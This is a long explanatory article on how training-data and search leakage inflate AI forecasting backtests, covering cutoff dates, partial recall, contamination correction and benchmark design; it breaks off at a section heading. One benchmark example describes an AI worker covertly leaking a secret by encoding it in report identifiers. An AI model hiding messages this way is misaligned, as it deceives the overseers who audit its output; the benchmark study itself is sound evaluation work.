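Tan and colleagues report that models were 147% more accurate on old data than on new data. They call this figure the maximum in one place and the average in another. It comes from tests of two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, which predicted share-price trends from past prices alone. The old data covered January 2023 to June 2024, and the new data covered October 2025 to April 2026.

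The 147% is the mean of 16 comparisons, and the median is about 99%. Two results for Claude pull up the mean. In one, Claude sorted six-month price changes into five categories, and its accuracy was 68.4% on the old data and 7.9% on the new, a relative gain of 770%. Random guessing would have scored 20%. The new score was so low partly because Claude almost never predicted large rises or falls, which made up 73% of the actual changes in the benchmark's long-term forecasts. A calmer market would have produced a smaller gain with the same amount of memorization.

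Leakage is still the obvious explanation for some of these results. With three categories, Gemini got 92.4% of the six-month trends right on the old data, and nobody forecasts share prices that well from past prices. The comparison is good evidence that the models remembered outcomes, but it also reflects a change in market conditions. And it measures accuracy, so the 147% is a poor guide to how much leakage would improve a Brier score on other questions.

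The study of simulated ignorance has a similar problem. Its gap of 0.13 in Brier score equals the gain from leakage only if the models would have done equally well on both sets of questions without leakage. The human forecasters did similarly on the two sets, but this doesn't show that the models would have, because the humans could read current news for both. Zhang and Stadie found gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 without leakage, so recency could account for a meaningful part of the 0.13. We can't simply subtract their gaps from it, because the questions and dates differ.

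### Why partial recall helps so much

A model may have picked up something related to an outcome without remembering the outcome itself. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a shift from the honest forecast towards the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is 0 if nothing leaked and 1 if the model fully recalls the outcome. The shift multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w, so it multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². If b₀ is the honest Brier score, then

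gain = b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model would honestly give a merger a 30% chance of closing by the end of March, and the merger closes.

| w | Forecast | Brier score | Gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.4900 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.2401 | 0.2499 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.3675 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.4900 | 100% |

Moving a forecast halfway to the truth brings three quarters of the possible gain, because halving the error cuts its square to a quarter. If the forecast without recall had been 90%, b₀ would have been 0.01, and full recall could have gained only 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most for outcomes to which the model would otherwise have given a low probability, so two backtests with the same share of leaked questions can have very different gains.

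The formula assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast towards the truth, but a confident article predicting that the merger would fail could have moved it away from the truth.

#### What the same shift does to calibration

We can use Zhang and Stadie's formula to infer the effect on the ECE, which they don't work out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 mergers a 30% chance of closing, and 30 of them close. With w = 0.5, its forecast rises to 65% for the 30 that close and falls to 15% for the 70 that don't. The Brier score improves from 0.21 to about 0.05, but the ECE rises from zero to 0.21. The model now looks badly underconfident, because all the mergers it gives a 65% chance close and none of those it gives a 15% chance do.

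Leakage can also make an overconfident model look better calibrated. Suppose a model gives each of 100 mergers a 90% chance of closing and only 60 close, so its ECE is 0.30. With w = 0.5, the forecasts become 95% for the 60 that close and 45% for the others, and the ECE falls to 0.21. The average forecast drops from 90% to 75%, which halves its gap from the 60% of mergers that closed. Whenever w is the same for every question, leakage multiplies this gap by 1 − w.

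Zhang and Stadie use the false underconfidence as a sign of leakage. They ask each question in several wordings, average the forecasts, and check whether the outcomes are systematically more extreme than the forecasts. But a model's real overconfidence can hide this sign. On questions where the crowd was unsure, the best temperature for correcting Qwen3.5's forecasts was at least 8, and a temperature of 8 turns a 90% forecast into 57%. So they must first recalibrate the model on questions without leakage. On real data, the result depended on how they recalibrated, so they don't use the method to estimate how much leakage improves the score.

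### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Measuring the gain requires information from outside the backtest, and a known cutoff date can provide some. Since legitimate knowledge should go stale gradually, a sudden change in the score at that date suggests leakage. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity. A simple version has four steps:

1. Select questions that resolved close to the cutoff, for example within 90 days.
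2. Score each forecast against the crowd's, which partly adjusts for difficulty.
3. Subtract the average score after the cutoff from the average score before it.
4. Repeat this at dates that are not cutoffs, where there should be no jump.

A stricter version fits separate trends before and after the cutoff and measures the gap between them at the cutoff. In simulations where performance declined smoothly and nothing leaked, the estimated gap averaged about zero.

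The method assumes that performance without memorized answers would not jump at the cutoff, that the published cutoff date is right, and that the model has no access to later text. The last assumption can fail when the model uses search tools. Tan and colleagues had 47 specialists check 500 event descriptions that an AI search system had collected for forecasts. Before further checks were added, 43 descriptions (8.6%) contained information from after their stated dates. One, dated June 13, 2025, included Japanese prime minister Shigeru Ishiba's resignation that September and a prediction market's payout on him as the "first leader out". Claude 4.5 Opus cited it and gave that outcome a 92% chance. Adding two AI fact-checkers reduced the number of leaks to eight.

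A jump measures leakage only near the cutoff, where there may be less of it. The training data may include little coverage of an event from the last weeks before the cutoff but hundreds of articles about one from a year earlier. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff are practically settled before it, such as who will win an election with decisive polls. Both effects make the jump smaller. Extending the estimate to all earlier questions requires an assumption about how performance without remembered outcomes would have changed further back in time.

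### Comparing with a clean model

Another approach is to compare the model with a control model that has not seen the outcomes. This is a difference-in-differences:

1. Find a control model whose cutoff comes before all of the questions.
2. Ask both models the same questions, some from before the tested model's cutoff and some from after it.
3. Calculate how much each model's Brier score worsens from the earlier questions to the later ones, after adjusting for differences in the mix of questions.
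4. Subtract the control's change from the tested model's change.

For example, suppose the tested model's score worsens from 0.12 on the earlier questions to 0.22 on the later ones, while the control's worsens from 0.20 to 0.24. The control's change of 0.04 is an estimate of how much recency and difficulty would have worsened the tested model's score. The remaining 0.06 of the tested model's 0.10 change is the estimated gain from leakage. Adding 0.06 to the measured 0.12 gives an adjusted score of 0.18 on the earlier questions.

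The control can be a worse forecaster overall, because the method compares only the changes in the two models' scores. But the comparison is valid only if both scores would have changed by the same amount without leakage. This is hard to arrange because a control that has seen none of the outcomes needs an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge is already more out of date than the tested model's when the questions begin.

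A weak control makes leakage look larger than it is. In the extreme case, a control that assigns 50% to every question scores 0.25 in both periods, so the estimated leakage in the example rises from 0.06 to 0.10 and includes the whole recency effect. Small models trained only on old text could easily have this problem. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for Qwen3.5, the estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure was significantly above zero. A control whose forecasts worsen faster than the tested model's as its knowledge ages has the opposite effect and can hide leakage.

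This adjusts the Brier score but not the calibration error. A researcher could in principle make the same comparison with the average gap between forecasts and outcomes, but Zhang and Stadie don't.

### Planting leakage on purpose

To test their methods where they knew the answer, Zhang and Stadie created two versions of a Qwen3.5 base model with 35 billion parameters. They trained both further on about 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text, mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. The documents stated the outcomes for the first version, while those for the second omitted the outcomes but kept the same topics, sources and lengths. Both versions therefore gained new background knowledge, but only the first gained leaked outcomes.

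The experiment covered the 988 questions left after the researchers excluded those that the base model already answered correctly with high confidence. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents. The difference in Brier score between the two versions was −0.003 with no copies, rose visibly to about 0.01 with one copy, and reached about 0.04 with 16 copies and 0.063 with 64.

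The partial-recall formula predicted the gains fairly well. The researchers estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved, which gave 0.24 for one copy and 0.42 for 64. They then sorted the questions into five groups by how wrong the version without leaked outcomes had been. The formula implies larger gains where those errors were larger, and at 64 copies the gain rose from 0.010 in the group with the smallest errors to 0.128 in the group with the largest. But the formula predicted an even larger gain for the last group, where the model seems to have used less of what it had read.

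Part of that pattern is automatic, because a forecast that was already almost right can't improve much. The researchers also sorted the questions by how unsure the crowd had been, which they could know before the outcomes. At 64 copies, the gains were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053 in the three groups, from least to most uncertain. Crowd uncertainty therefore did not identify the questions with the most leakage.

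#### Why the jump was too large

Someone who knew nothing about the planted documents could have detected them from the jump at the artificial cutoff in April 2026. The jump was 0.052 for the version with leaked outcomes, compared with 0.012 for the other version and −0.014 at a date 120 days earlier. But the true average gain on the 988 questions was 0.024, less than half the jump.

One reason is that the leaked outcomes also changed the model's forecasts on other questions. Of those outcomes, 83% were "no", and the model learned to lean towards "no". On 543 later questions that no planted document covered, it gave "yes" a probability about 10 points lower than the other version did. This did little harm before the cutoff, where about 18% of the answers were "yes", but after the cutoff, where 35.5% were "yes", it worsened the Brier score by 0.028 and so made the jump larger. Because the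 model's forecasts on new questions had also shifted, even a perfect estimate of the gain on old questions would not have described its calibration on new ones.

The experiment used one base model and a form of additional training that takes little compute. The planted documents were more concentrated and alike than ordinary news, which probably exaggerated the model's bias towards "no".

### Results for deployed models

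Zhang and Stadie then tested models whose training data they did not know. For four models, they measured the jump at each model's own cutoff relative to two controls, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. For five, they used GPT-5 as the control and compared scores before and after July 2025. Positive estimates suggest leakage.

| Model | Control | Estimate (95% interval) | Smallest effect the test could reliably detect |
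|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Two models | −0.009 (−0.055 to 0.055) | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Two models | 0.022 (−0.092 to 0.066) | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Two models | −0.051 (−0.130 to 0.007) | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Two models | 0.034 (−0.007 to 0.070) | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5 | 0.020 (−0.063 to 0.074) | 0.098 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5 | −0.016 (−0.058 to 0.010) | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 | −0.034 (−0.088 to 0.000) | 0.062 |
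| GLM-4.7 | GPT-5 | −0.031 (−0.076 to −0.002) | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5 | 0.000 (−0.039 to 0.026) | 0.046 |

None of the estimates is significantly above zero, but the tests could have missed sizable effects. The last column gives the smallest true effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting. Only three of the nine tests could reliably have detected a jump of 0.052, the size that the planted documents produced.

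The comparisons with GPT-5 have further weaknesses. Qwen's developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026, so Qwen may have seen outcomes from both before and after July 2025, and equal leakage in both periods would cancel out. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, which suggests GPT-5 was not a well-matched control for them. GPT-5's score may have worsened more over time than theirs would have without leakage.

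#### The exception

GPT-5.5 showed clearer signs of leakage in a different comparison. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made before the events were settled, so they can't contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with ForecastBench forecasts from two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's score relative to theirs was 0.078 better in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after it, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124.

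This is fairly good evidence of leakage near the cutoff, though the size is uncertain. The comparison has only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. Changing the window from 90 days to 60 gave an estimate of 0.087, and changing it to 120 gave 0.061. The researchers also found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates without a cutoff, including a significant one of 0.030 in April 2026. The table's lower estimate for GPT-5.5, 0.034, is consistent with leakage because its two controls had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have remembered some of the same outcomes, which would hide part of the effect.

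The method also found leakage where other evidence pointed to it. On dated programming problems, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had jumps of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points at their cutoffs, though adjusting for difficulty weakened Claude's result. The comparison sometimes failed with newer models. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, probably because the controls improved on the later problems more than GPT-5 did.

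### How the effect grows with repeated exposure

Other experiments have planted test questions in training data, mostly to study accuracy. For Hubble, researchers trained pairs of language models on the same text, except that one model in each pair also saw questions and answers from standard tests, inserted between 1 and 256 times. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed the published results for the 8-billion-parameter models. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, four copies by 7.5, 16 by 21 and 256 by 40. This is stronger evidence about pretraining than the Qwen experiment, which only added training to a finished base model. But the tests have no dates, so we can't use Hubble to measure how leakage combines with recency.

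Many of these tests are multiple-choice, so a model needs only enough memory to prefer the right option, which is less than it needs to write out a full solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on one to ten copies solved hardly any more problems than models trained on none, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

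These gains were fragile. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none. With 1,000 copies, adding the usual amount of randomness to the output cut scores by up to a factor of 40, because one wrong token can derail a memorized solution. Longer solutions were also harder to reproduce. But the models were tiny and started with almost no mathematical ability, so the study can't show whether a larger model would learn something more general from the same problems.

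A single copy did raise the probabilities the models assigned to the correct solutions, beyond what Schaeffer and colleagues estimated any amount of clean training could achieve. Confidence calculated from token probabilities might therefore change even with too few copies to affect accuracy, though they did not measure calibration.

When a model sees test questions matters more than how many copies it sees. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) included test questions three times in fine-tuning, the much shorter training that follows pretraining. A Mistral model's accuracy on those questions rose from 45.1% to 89.2% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 97.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Rewording the questions lowered accuracy only to 87.5% and 97.1%.

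Suppressing a model's memory while it answers also doesn't reliably recover the score it would get without memorized answers. One existing method, which adjusts the model's answers after repeated sampling, lowered the Mistral model's accuracy on the leaked MMLU questions to 22.4%, half the accuracy of a clean version.

### Correcting scores with planted questions

A developer could plant test questions in its own training data to correct the model's score later. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose inserting a few randomly chosen questions a known number of times in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. The developer then knows for certain that the model has seen these questions and has not seen some others, and can use both groups to learn the signs of memorization in this model.

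The correction uses two estimates for each question. One is the probability that the model saw it, which comes from a membership score such as Min-K%++. The other is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without seeing it, which comes from a different model's answers. Each question then counts as

P(seen) × P(correct if unseen) + (1 − P(seen)) × observed result

where the observed result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model answers a question correctly, but there is an 80% chance that it saw the question and a 50% chance that it would have been right anyway. The answer counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A simpler correction ignores the second estimate and gives less weight to questions the model probably saw.

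The researchers tested these corrections on the Hubble models, where the clean model in each pair supplies the right answer. In each simulated test of 500 questions, the contaminated model had seen 30%. These are the typical errors in the estimated MMLU score, in percentage points:

| Questions the model had seen | No correction | Less weight for questions probably seen | Both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
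| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

Correction works well when the model has seen a random selection of questions many times, but it makes the result less accurate when the model has seen mostly easy questions, which it would have answered correctly anyway. A single copy of a question is hard to correct for because membership scores barely detect it, but it also has little effect on the result.

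About ten planted questions were enough to turn a membership score into a usable probability, and Wikipedia passages often worked almost as well as questions from the test itself. Predicting what the model would have answered took several hundred questions. But only the developer can plant text, and Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies, not paraphrases.

They also corrected only accuracy. To correct calibration, a developer would have to estimate both whether the model would have been right and how confident it would have been if it had not seen each question in training. Forecasting questions are even harder to correct for, because the method needs some questions that the model has not seen. A developer can keep a test question out of the training data, but the outcome of an election will be in thousands of news articles.

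## Writing questions whose answers came after training

Correcting a score for remembered outcomes is hard, so it is better to use questions whose outcomes the model can't have seen. A resolved question is clean for a model if the outcome came after all the model's training data, if the question would have been in the test whichever way it turned out, and if nothing the model reads during the test reveals the outcome. Many questions that look clean fail at least one of these conditions.

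### Unreliable cutoff dates

Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, not to separate training data from test data. The date may cover only pretraining. Later training, for example on users' preferences between answers, can add newer facts.

Their example is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. The researchers then changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) to give its cutoff as November 2023. This time it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on November 15. The researchers could not confirm that this was a leak, because the press had discussed a possible November visit in October and the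 model could have guessed the date.

A system prompt can also contain facts from after the model's training cutoff. The one for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Anthropic publishes two dates for many of its models. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and the "training data cutoff" can be later. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are January and July 2025, so a test that starts after the reliable date could include six months of events covered in the model's training data. Question writers can easily pick the wrong date. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a reliable cutoff of August 2025 and a training data cutoff of January 2026, but its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training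 data.

#### Measuring where knowledge ends

Researchers can estimate the real boundary by testing a model on facts from successive months. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts that became public around that month. A model's accuracy is typically high for the earliest months, then declines and levels off, and the paper defines the boundary as the first month at the low level.

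The boundary for GPT-5.6 Sol was June 2026, four months after its official cutoff of February 16. The boundary for GPT-6 Astra was two months after its official date. The boundaries for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 matched the published months. Accuracy can also decline slowly. Sol's started falling after November 2025, so for about half a year it could answer questions about some new facts but not others.

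In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) found recall boundaries that mostly fell before the models' official cutoffs. Jia gave models only a date and asked 20 times for the market outcome that followed. A model's boundary was the last month for which it still showed more than a small tendency to recall an outcome. Of the seven models with both a measurable boundary and an official cutoff, five had a boundary three to eight months before the cutoff, one had a boundary that matched it, and one had a boundary a month after it.

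The two studies tested mostly different models, but both included Claude Haiku 4.5. Jia put its boundary at October 2024, while Li and colleagues put it at February 2025, with a wide margin of error. The difference in method may matter more than the difference in models, because a model can recognize the right answer among four options even when it doesn't remember it well enough to produce it.

Models may also answer "I don't know" to questions they can answer correctly. On questions from January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was right 54% of the time when it had to choose one of four options, but it answered "I don't know" 96% of the time when that was allowed. A test that accepts this answer can therefore place the model's knowledge boundary too early.

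That caution applies to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), which asked models about 1,713 news events and told them to admit when they didn't know. It found that some models' knowledge falls in steps. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped in February 2023 and again in December 2024, which may reflect separate stages of training. It also found that asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. Grok 4 gave November 2023, but the test supported its developer's date, which was a year later.

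Setting the cutoff date too early lets in questions whose outcomes the model has memorized, which is worse than setting it too late and losing some usable questions. Measuring the cutoff by testing the model is therefore most useful for detecting that the published date is too early. It can't show that all later questions are safe, because a model may have memorized a famous election result from a month for which it has learned few financial facts.

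#### Release date or buffer

The safest simple rule is to use only events settled after the model's release, since a model that doesn't change can't have trained on later text. The alternative is to add a buffer of a few months to the stated cutoff, which leaves more questions but can be too short. The dates for GPT-6 Astra, from Li and colleagues and from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), show the difference:

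| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 30 | Stated knowledge cutoff |
| About May | End of OpenAI's web crawl |
| June | Measured boundary on financial questions |
| August 6 | Latest date for collecting training data |
| September 3 | Release |

A two-month buffer would end on June 30, five weeks before OpenAI stopped collecting data. The summary doesn't specify what the latest data was, and that data may contain little news. But OpenAI also used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, in which people may discuss current events. Zhang and Stadie allowed 30 days after each model's published cutoff, which would have been about three months too short for GPT-5.6 Sol.

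Even the release date is an upper bound on the date of the training data only if the model stays the same. Pęzik and colleagues consider it a hard limit for models with public weights but less reliable for those available only through a company's interface. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its training-data rules tells developers that train a released model further to update their public summary. Researchers should therefore record which version of a model answered the questions and when.

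The safe period also differs between models. Jia found that five models had boundaries inside the period from early 2025 onward, which a researcher might have treated as "post-cutoff" for all of them. In a test that asked models to date a set of economic figures, one model succeeded on 11 of the 16 usable answers from that period, but on only 3 of 8 after its own boundary.

### Outcomes that the grading date gives away

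Some questions reveal their answers by being in a backtest. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher in 2025 could grade the question only because she had died. A model with access to the test date can infer that the answer is "no" without having memorized her death.

Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and found it in published datasets. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in *PROPHET* (2025), which had all resolved by August 2024.

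The flaw distorts measured calibration even if the model hasn't learned to exploit it. Suppose a site has 200 questions about whether something will happen before 2036, and a well-calibrated model gives each a 30% chance. By 2026, 20 of the events have happened. A researcher who collects only the resolved questions gets those 20, all with the answer "yes". The model looks underconfident by 70 points, with a Brier score of 0.49. A model that had learned the pattern and answered 99% every time would score 0.0001.

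The remedy is to include a question only if the researcher could check every possible answer on the grading date. This means choosing questions by their deadlines, not by whether they have resolved. A question about whether something would happen before July 2026 is acceptable in December 2026, because by then the researcher could confirm either a "yes" or a "no".

### Questions written after the outcome

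Forecasting sites produce a limited number of good questions, so some researchers have language models write more from news articles. A model might use an article from November 2024 to write a question, worded as if it were still October, about whether the reported event will happen.

Questions written from the news are skewed, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. They cover schools closing in Nevada, but not schools staying open in Washington. The questions can also be far too specific. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025) presents a dataset made this way, which includes a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand. A forecaster would normally give it almost no chance, but one who knew that the question came from a news story would lean towards "yes". Paleka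 and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they call this a subjective judgment.

They also tested whether the questions contained clues to their answers. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the dataset's earlier questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any news. The model could not have seen the outcomes in training, and it was too weak to do much forecasting. It got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right (guessing would get 50%) and up to 80% of the four-option questions (guessing would get 25%). On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59%.

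A large model could pick up the same clues and look both accurate and well calibrated. Its confidence would then depend on how the researchers made the dataset, and would be of little use for questions people ask before an event.

Writing the questions better helps only partly. When Paleka and colleagues repeated the process with a newer model and improved prompts, DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-option questions right. Adding altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer balances the answers but leaves the questions too specific.

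Questions can be missing for the same reason. If a company closes early in 2025, newspapers stop writing about it, and nobody later writes a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the answer would have been zero. A researcher can avoid both problems by choosing the subjects before the outcomes are known, for example by asking the same question about every company in a stock index.

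#### Rewriting an old question

Having a language model rewrite an old question leaves the event and its outcome the same, so the model being tested may still give a memorized answer, as Chai and colleagues found with reworded test questions. Rewriting can even hide the problem, because a search for copied text will no longer find the question in the training data. If the rewriting model was trained on text about the outcome, it may also add a detail that mattered only in hindsight. No study seems to have measured how often this happens with forecasting questions.

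Model-written questions can still be useful when the facts are new. In FinCutBench, Li and colleagues had GPT write 70 of each month's 200 questions from research reports, and a program generated the rest from economic and market data. For the three models they checked, accuracy declined over time on both kinds of question.

#### Wrong grades

Automatic grading adds errors of its own. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for a system that looked up outcomes with an AI search engine. If 3% of outcomes were graded wrongly, claims that a perfectly calibrated forecaster made with 99% confidence would appear to come true only about 96% of the time, so the forecaster would look overconfident.

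The errors also give forecasters a reason to be less honest under the logarithmic score, which punishes a confident miss severely. Paleka and colleagues work out a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If a share η of the grades is wrong, the best limit on how close a forecast should come to 0% or 100% is

t = 2η ÷ (1 + 2η)

If 3% of grades were wrong, a forecaster would do best by keeping every forecast between 5.7% and 94.3%. A test of very confident forecasts therefore needs especially reliable grading.

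### Search results from after the as-of date

Even if a question is newer than a model's training data, its answer can still leak if the model can search the web. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call leakage from the information supplied to a model "feature leakage" and leakage from its training "parametric leakage". Researchers usually try to prevent feature leakage by telling the search engine to return only pages from before the as-of date.

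El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how much later information gets past search engines' date filters. They collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using Google's date filter with the question's opening date as the limit. They did the same on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. A language model then judged how much each page revealed about the answer.

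| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving strong evidence of the outcome | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The later information reached the results in several ways:

- **Updated pages.** For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, which its owners had kept updating through 2023.
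- **Related articles.** A 2016 article on the same subject had a box of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

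Leakage was more common with older as-of dates, probably because the pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the as-of date was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

The researchers then had a model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast 93 questions that opened in 2025, after its training cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages that gave strong evidence or revealed the answer. This is good evidence that search leakage can produce apparent skill on questions whose answers the model can't have memorized. But the experiment exaggerates the usual effect, because every question had at least one page labeled as revealing the answer, and the model didn't have to find the leaked pages among the others. The same model also labeled the pages. Its labels matched human labels exactly for 76%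 of a sample when the two lowest levels were treated as one. The study didn't measure calibration.

#### Rankings and filters

A search engine's ranking can leak information about later events even when every page it returns is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, and got prominent results about US politics, although the date became associated with US politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. In a search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology ranked prominently, although it became famous only during the pandemic. These examples don't measure how common the problem is, and it is hard to prove what caused a particular ranking. An audit that checks pages one at a time, like the one by El Lahib and colleagues, can't detect this kind of leak.

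Deleting pages that contain later information is also imperfect, because some slip through and the deletions can bias what remains. Suppose an article predicted that a merger would fail, and its publisher later added that the merger had succeeded. Deleting the updated article also removes the prediction, which would have misled a forecaster at the time, so the question becomes easier than it was.

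A stronger safeguard is to search a fixed collection of pages saved before the as-of date. The ranking method should also date from before then, or be as simple as counting matching words, though such a method may find fewer useful pages. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved pages but didn't test how much leakage this prevents.

### Problems with exactly known probabilities

Researchers can't tell from the outcome of a single real question whether a 70% forecast was right. They can avoid this problem, and avoid waiting for events, by generating cases from rules that determine the exact probability of each answer.

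Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three such worlds for *ProbabilityBench*. In one, a model reads a description of a paper and estimates the chance that a conference will accept the paper. In another, it estimates the chance that a company will default on its debts. The third is an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter.

The audit is simple enough to work through by hand. The worker gives each report a 16-letter identifier. Half the time, it leaks the secret by putting it at a position that depends on the type of report, which is the 13th letter for an error report. Otherwise, all 16 letters are random. One memo describes an error report with the identifier bygo-uzdl-bvqu-hrjt and reveals that the secret is between a and h. The 13th letter is h, which is in that range. A leaking worker with one of those eight secrets would write h one time in 8, and an honest worker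 one time in 26, so

chance of a leak = (1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 = 76.5%

The memo doesn't give the rule about positions. Models have to learn what they can from other memos with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues score each forecast by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probability. If the true probability is p and the model's is q,

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

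This score is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. In the audit example, the true probability is 76.5%, so a forecast of 95% scores 0.198 and one of 99% scores 0.545, even if the worker did leak the secret. Remembering the outcome of a particular case therefore doesn't help. The researchers confirmed a similar point about accuracy by giving some AI agents access to the test's recorded outcomes. The agents could match every outcome, but when the researchers graded the same answers against the true probabilities, the agents' average accuracy was below the best possible.

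The main comparison covered 16 models, each given 25 solved examples. GPT-5.6 Terra was closest to the true probabilities for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was closest in the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence on peer review rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50.

These problems test whether a model can turn incomplete evidence into a sensible probability. They leave out much of what makes real forecasting hard, such as finding the evidence, judging whether a source is reliable, and noticing that the world has changed. The memos also use fixed templates. A model could do well on these problems and still be badly calibrated about real papers or companies. Because the researchers invented the rules, a model could even do worse by relying on accurate knowledge of how real conferences work.

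Memory can still matter somewhat. The paper gives the rule about letter positions, so a later model could learn it in training and calculate the right probabilities without the examples. Using new rules would prevent this, unlike using new cases of the same rule.

### Checking one question

Suppose in December 2026 a researcher wants to test GPT-6 Astra with an as-of date of October 1. The researcher proposes asking whether the Federal Open Market Committee will raise US interest rates before the end of 2027.

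1. **Can the researcher grade every possible answer now?** No, because only "yes" could be certain by December 2026. The researcher changes the question to whether the committee will raise rates at its October 2026 meeting.
2. **Did the outcome come after training?** Yes, if the tested version is the one from September 3. The June meeting would have come after the stated April cutoff, but before OpenAI finished collecting training data.
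3. **Would the question be in the test if the outcome had been different?** It would if the researcher asks about every scheduled meeting in the test period. Choosing October because newspapers reported a surprise would bring back the bias of questions written from the news.
4. **Does anything the model reads reveal the outcome?** The researcher checks the system prompt, turns off live search and supplies only pages saved by October 1. Any economic figures should be the ones available on that date, as in Jia's test, because agencies often revise them later.
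5. **Is the grade reliable?** The question should define a rise as an increase in the committee's target range, and the committee's own announcement should settle it.
6. **Could the model be repeating other people's forecasts?** Possibly, if a prediction market had published odds on the October meeting before the model's training ended. That wouldn't reveal the outcome, but good calibration might then belong to the market. The researcher should look for such odds and compare the model's forecast with them.
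7. **Does the question add independent evidence?** It adds one outcome to the record. Further questions about mortgage rates or bond yields that month would add less than their number suggests, because the same decision could affect all of them.

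## Benchmarks built on events that have not happened yet

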